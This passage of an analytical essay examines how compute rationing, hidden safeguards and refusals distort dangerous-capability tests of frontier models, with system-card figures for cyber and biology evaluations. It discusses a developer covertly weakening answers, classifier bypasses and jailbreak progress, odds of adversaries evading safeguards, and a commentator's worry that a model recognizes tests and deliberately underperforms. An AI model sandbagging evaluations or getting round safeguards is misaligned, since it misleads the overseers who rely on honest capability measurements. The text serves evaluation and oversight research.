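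Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That average is a poor guide to an evaluator's risk, because someone testing whether a model can speed up AI development would mostly send requests of the targeted kind. A weakened answer would look like inability, and the model would be correctly logged as Fable 5. In effect, this is sandbagging by the developer, although its purpose was to hinder competitors, not to lower test scores.

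Researchers objected strongly. One of them, Nathan Lambert, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized and revised the card on June 11, two days after the launch. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, and the API returns a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic hid the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic nevertheless called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A developer that keeps a safeguard secret from attackers could still tell trusted evaluators about it in confidence.

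The episode shows that a developer can limit a capability without telling users. Anthropic did not publish scores with and without the hidden limits, so we can't tell from this episode how much performance Fable 5 lost.

### Apparent difficulty and apparent danger

Technical wording can lead a system that rations compute by apparent difficulty to reason more, but it can also trigger a safeguard's classifier for dangerous-looking requests. Saxton reports that "vulnerability", "exploit" and even "fix" could trigger Fable 5's classifier.

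In a test of the whole product, these effects can cancel out, as in this hypothetical example.

| | Technical wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's success rate | 45% | 25% |
| Weaker model's success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of requests sent to the weaker model | 60% | 10% |
| Success rate of the product | 24% | 23.5% |

Wording changes the strong model's success rate by 20 percentage points, and an adversary who got past the classifier could gain all 20. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that wording hardly matters.

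Rationing and safeguards also call for different measurements. Operators ration compute to save money and usually don't object if a user pays for more, so a test that leaves compute low misses capability that an adversary can get. A safeguard is meant to deny the capability, so a low score may mean that it is working.

Testing the product with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary subscriber could do, provided the evaluator tries as hard as the subscriber would to evade them. Estimating what a thief could do with the model's weights requires a test without safeguards, at high effort. Anthropic's system card reports both kinds of test, using Mythos 5 for the underlying capability and Fable 5 for the public product. Anthropic kept the same pairing for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

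An adversary who sometimes gets past the safeguard falls between these cases. Suppose each attempt to bypass the classifier in the example has a 20% chance of success. With technical wording, the adversary would have a 17% chance of completing the task in one attempt (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 10%) and an 89% chance of at least one bypass in ten independent attempts. The score without safeguards then becomes the better guide, unless the developer detects the attempts and closes the account.

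Bypassing Fable 5's classifiers seems much harder than that. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior). But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. Amazon researchers later found a narrower bypass that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so this bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get.

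### What an outside evaluator needs to see

An evaluator needs to know which model answered at every step of every attempt, at what effort and with how many reasoning tokens. A total for the whole attempt isn't enough, because in the Claude Code transcripts the turns that failed had no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning could have made the total look normal.

The record should also show whether a safeguard intervened. Developers already provide some of this information. Anthropic (2026) says that if an API user turns on automatic fallback for Fable 5, the response shows when a fallback has occurred. Evaluators can then publish separate scores for the attempts the intended model completed and for the product as a whole. The first score needs careful interpretation because the classifier may have removed the tasks that matter most, such as the harmful ones on a hacking test.

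The date and software version matter too. The Claude Code bug would have been hard to spot from token counts, because the model did reason and the software then discarded the reasoning. It also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which automated tests probably seldom include. Evaluators would have a better chance of noticing such a change if they repeated a fixed set of tasks after each update, including some long and interrupted sessions.

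No log available to users would have shown the original limits on AI-development requests. To find them, an evaluator would need the developer either to disclose them or to provide a version of the model without safeguards. With that version, the evaluator could run the same tasks on both models at the same effort and compare the results.

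## How developers and public institutes set compute in their safety tests

Rationing can distort a test only if the product sets the amount of compute. Developers can avoid this with their own models, and OpenAI appears to have done so from the launch of GPT-5. The dangerous-capability results it reported then were for gpt-5-thinking specifically, so ChatGPT's router presumably was not involved.

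OpenAI also ran those tests at the model's maximum verbosity, higher than the "high" option available to developers. But verbosity controls the length of the answer, and a model can write a long answer after reasoning only briefly.

A model can still ration its own reasoning when testers choose it directly. Whether a test makes up for this depends on the effort setting, the token budget and the number of attempts.

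### Settings in the published tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's own tests and AISI's. The later card for GPT-6 Astra gives more detail about compute. In the table, "not named" means the written description of the test doesn't give the setting.

| Model | Test | Effort or token budget | Attempts per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Capture-the-flag | Not named | 16 | OpenAI |
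| GPT-5.5 | Capture-the-flag and simulated networks | Not named | 16 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's short cyber tasks | Up to 50 million tokens | At least 5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's 32-step network attack | Up to 100 million tokens | 10 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | Several effort levels | 5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym (turning known flaws into attacks) | Success reported by output tokens; cap not named | Not named | OpenAI |
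| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | Total output tokens reported | 4 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Ultra effort, up to 64 subagents | Not named | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's biology tests | Not named | Not named | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's Zero Energy network | Median cost of $168 per run | 12 | Constantin |

A developer's settings for general benchmarks don't show which settings it used in safety tests. For example, Anthropic ran TerminalBench on Mythos 5 at high effort, but it may have used another setting for its biology tests.

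The cyber tests give a model many chances to succeed. On the capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI made 16 attempts and reported pass@12. The usual estimate of pass@k from n attempts with c successes is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If OpenAI used this formula, one success in 16 attempts counts as 75% and two count as 95%. A model that reasoned too little on most attempts would still get nearly full credit for a task if it reasoned long enough on two of them.

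In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, retries raised the success rate on expert-level tasks from 66.7% on a single attempt to 90.5% within five attempts, OpenAI reports. If the tasks had all been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 99.6%. Retries therefore helped little on some of the tasks. More tokens per attempt might have helped with those, since AISI found that performance was still rising at its token limits.

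OpenAI presents some of GPT-6 Astra's results as capability curves, which McFadyen and colleagues recommend in place of single scores. On ExploitGym, it reports success as a function of output tokens, with no time limit. On SRE-Bench, it adds up the tokens from all four attempts, so readers can compare several attempts with one long attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench challenges in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

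Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort tested, so rationing compute can't have lowered its score on that test.

### What a long test found

In the most demanding test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave the model source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a real browser and a real operating system. After 29 hours, Astra ran its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. With a limit of one day, OpenAI would have recorded a failure on the browser. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

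Irregular tested Astra separately and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest suite, including attacks on browsers and phones, but none of the seven in the top category. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, and its targets may have been harder than OpenAI's. OpenAI has not named the products Astra attacked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in results came from compute.

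OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, partly because of long tests that OpenAI ran itself. Irregular's results alone would have been weaker evidence for that rating. When a model is close to a threshold, the test setup can therefore affect which safeguards a developer applies.

The long tests may still understate what a skilled attacker could do with Astra. OpenAI's experts could supervise the model for safety, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, both of which a skilled attacker would do.

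### Refusals in biology tests

Refusals affect biology scores more visibly than compute does. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model reaches its "High" level in biology, meaning the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Each test has an indicative threshold based on how experts performed. Because Astra refuses many dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates the score it would get if every refusal counted as correct.

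| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scores below the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things people mostly learn by doing the work, but above it if refusals are counted as correct. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused 16. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored 86%, which is still above the threshold.

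OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound but also warns that its evaluations give a lower bound on potential capabilities. The adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, so a question that Astra answered wrongly after too little reasoning still counts as wrong.

The written descriptions of these tests don't specify an effort level. The virology results come with a note on how OpenAI estimated the API cost, so their chart probably shows scores at several levels of spending. A higher budget could conceivably raise Astra's score above the one threshold it missed, but that wouldn't change the safeguards, because OpenAI already treats the model as High.

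More compute would matter most for the next level, "Critical", which a model reaches in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the engineering without human help. Astra fell short on all four of the tests OpenAI now uses for this level. In one, the model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, even though Astra is much stronger on many other tasks, so a lack of reasoning probably isn't the main limit on this test. The other three results are harder to interpret without scores at several compute budgets.

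In one retired test, Astra had to identify which of five similar proteins binds to a target. It scored 0.0%, although the older Sol had scored 7.6%. A helpful-only version of Astra, trained not to refuse, also scored 0.0%, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. Reasoning-token counts could help show whether the model tried and failed or stopped early.

Outside testers can face the same problems. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio describes testing the same underlying model with different safeguards. One version had OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, and another had no biological safeguards. The first version initially answered most requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A tester with access only to the updated version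 would have learned nothing about the model's ability on that task.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scored slightly lower than the previous model on the High-level tests, and worries that it may be recognizing the tests and deliberately underperforming. Refusals, chance or shorter reasoning could also explain the drop.

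### Does a Pro mode need its own tests?

The dispute over Pro modes is about whether testing a model at one level of compute is enough when the developer also sells a higher level. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI for releasing o3-pro in June 2025 without a separate system card.

Two months later, OpenAI explained that, except in biology, it could use the ordinary GPT-5 results for the Pro mode, which was the same model with parallel compute. Parallel compute can raise some scores, and gpt-5-thinking was close to the High threshold, so OpenAI ran the biology tests on the Pro mode too. It applied the High safeguards to both.

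The criticism returned in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics first described Pro as a new leading model released without safety tests. After readers pointed to OpenAI's explanation from 2025, the critics conceded that "system" was probably a better word than "model", but argued that the distinction may not matter to someone trying to cause a catastrophe, who would use whatever product worked best.

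OpenAI had accepted that a model near a threshold might need separate tests in Pro mode. The critics' main remaining complaint was that OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether GPT-5.4 was near a threshold, or whether OpenAI had run such tests without publishing them.

OpenAI's rules give the critics some support. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks, says that capability tests should approximate everything the relevant adversary could get from the model, including by using the highest tier of system settings. On a plain reading, that covers a Pro mode available to any paying subscriber.

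With GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept the general rule but tested Pro separately where it thought the extra compute could materially change the risk. These tests provide some of the little public evidence on how much Pro adds:

- On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% expert baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals, and Pro scored 81.67%.
- On a set of general biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%.
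- On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, both did slightly better than earlier models.

The first result is less important than it looks. If the test used the same 60 questions as the Astra card, 81.67% is 49 correct answers, only one more than the baseline. The biochemistry result is more informative because GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored only 30.97%. Pro improved on that score by 8.29 points, about six times the ordinary GPT-5.5's gain.

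OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if scores on the biochemistry tasks rose by 30%, by which it seems to have meant percentage points. Pro's gain was well short of that. But Pro's score was 27% higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking's in relative terms, so it would have come close to the threshold if OpenAI had meant a relative increase. The ordinary model, with a relative gain of 4%, would not have.

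The ordinary model's results are therefore a reasonable proxy for Pro's when both are far from a threshold, but a poor one when they are close to it. Their shared weights justify using one model's results for the other better in some tests than in others. Both modes have the same training to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to solve a hard problem can depend on how many solutions the model explores.

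Testing Pro modes separately probably matters less for hacking than for biology. A tester who makes 16 attempts at a hacking task already gets much of the benefit of parallel compute. Answers in biology are harder to check, so a Pro mode that selects well among its own answers could provide help that repeated attempts wouldn't.

Outside researchers could measure how much of Pro's advantage any API customer can reproduce, without needing OpenAI's cooperation. They could have the ordinary model answer each question several times, with a summary of its reasoning, and then choose the best answer. They could then compare the results with those from a single answer and from Pro.

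GPT-6 Astra also has a separate Pro variant for paid plans, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity test used up to 64 subagents, well beyond an ordinary single run, but the written descriptions of Astra's biology tests mention no Pro run. It is therefore unclear whether Pro would score higher in biology, which matters most for the Critical tests because Astra has already reached High.

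### Matching the budget to the adversary

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes matching a test to the adversary. An evaluator who does this has to consider the adversary's money, skill and time, and can calculate roughly how many attempts the test needs to account for money.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the adversary can afford k attempts. The adversary has an even chance of at least one success if

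(1 − p)^k = 0.5.

At that value of p, the chance that an evaluator sees n failures in a row is 0.5^(n/k). To bring this down to 5%, the evaluator needs

n = k × log₂(20) ≈ 4.3k.

If every test attempt fails, an evaluator needs more than four times as many attempts as the adversary can make to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the adversary has an even chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the evaluator uses as much compute per attempt as the adversary.

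Published tests run far too few trials to rule out an even chance of success for an attacker who can make more than a few attempts. GPT-5.5 failed one of OpenAI's 15 simulated network scenarios in all 16 trials, which rules out an even chance only for an attacker limited to three attempts. At the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, an attacker with $10,000 could make about 60 attempts on one network. To rule out an even chance for that attacker, an evaluator would need about 257 runs, costing about $43,000. A large developer could afford that for one scenario, but an academic group testing fifty probably could not.

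Evaluators can learn about rare successes with less compute by giving credit for partial progress. On ExploitBench, for example, OpenAI checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the vulnerable code to taking full control. A model that repeatedly gets most of the way is more worrying than one that never starts, even if neither completes the attack. But extrapolating from partial progress requires judgment, because the last step may be much harder than the others.

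Testers can match an attacker's budget more easily than an attacker's skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, had cyber experts work with GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI reports that when the launch version refused, the experts switched to a version that refused less often. This setup is closer to a skilled attacker using the model as an assistant than a fully autonomous test is.

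Testers may also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. An adversary can spend months learning how to get the best results from a model, which is another reason to keep testing after release.

### Rules on elicitation and reporting

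The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025, covers elicitation in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. Developers who sign it commit to minimizing the risk of under-elicitation, and the code lists adjusting test-time compute as one way to do so. Their testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant malicious actors, and the test setup must reflect how people are expected to use the model. Developers must also provide enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

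The code doesn't specify a number of tokens or attempts. This is sensible, because a fixed number would soon be out of date, but it lets developers reach very different conclusions about how much compute a malicious actor could afford. Regulators can check those conclusions only if developers record the budgets they used.

A capability curve is the most useful form of disclosure because it shows whether performance had leveled off or was still rising at the highest budget tested. A 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes the simpler proposal that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget they used.

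When a model rations its own reasoning, the declared token limit doesn't show how much it used. A developer could truthfully declare a limit of 100 million tokens even if the model stopped after 2 million on most tasks. Reporting the tokens used on failed attempts would reveal this. The number of failures that ended at the limit would be especially useful, because a larger budget is most likely to help on those attempts.

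### When strong elicitation overstates the danger

A test with a high budget can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI believes that familiarity with old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI built a second version of the test with vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on it, so memory doesn't explain most of its advantage.

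AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its Zero Energy results don't reflect public use, where safeguards are active.

In biology, the largest uncertainty is whether good answers lead to successful laboratory work. OpenAI's o3, from the first half of 2025, scored 42.0% on SecureBio's virology test, while human experts averaged 22.6%, according to the GPT-5 card. If test scores translated directly into practical help, models of that generation should have made novices much more capable in the laboratory.

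In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, using a randomized trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory. Participants who could use AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of tasks. Unlike the results of a written test, these results also reflect problems that arise in carrying out advice. The novices also asked the models their own questions, so they may have gotten less from them than an expert evaluator would.

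The result is good evidence that written tests can overstate the immediate danger from novices, but it doesn't show that AI gave no help. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size with evenly divided participants would have found a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time.

The trial also can't show how much current models help. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion that Astra should count as High in biology. Such a study would need newer models and could give one group of novices prompts and effort settings chosen by experts. Any improvement over novices who used the model in their own way would measure the practical benefit of better elicitation.

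The risk from skilled adversaries has to be assessed separately. A novice may fail because of poor laboratory technique, and a written answer does little to fix that. An experienced biologist already has the technique but may be held back by planning, design or an unfamiliar method, and more reasoning from the model could help with these. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. CAISI tested whether the model could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and the results did not indicate a broad increase in dangerous capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.
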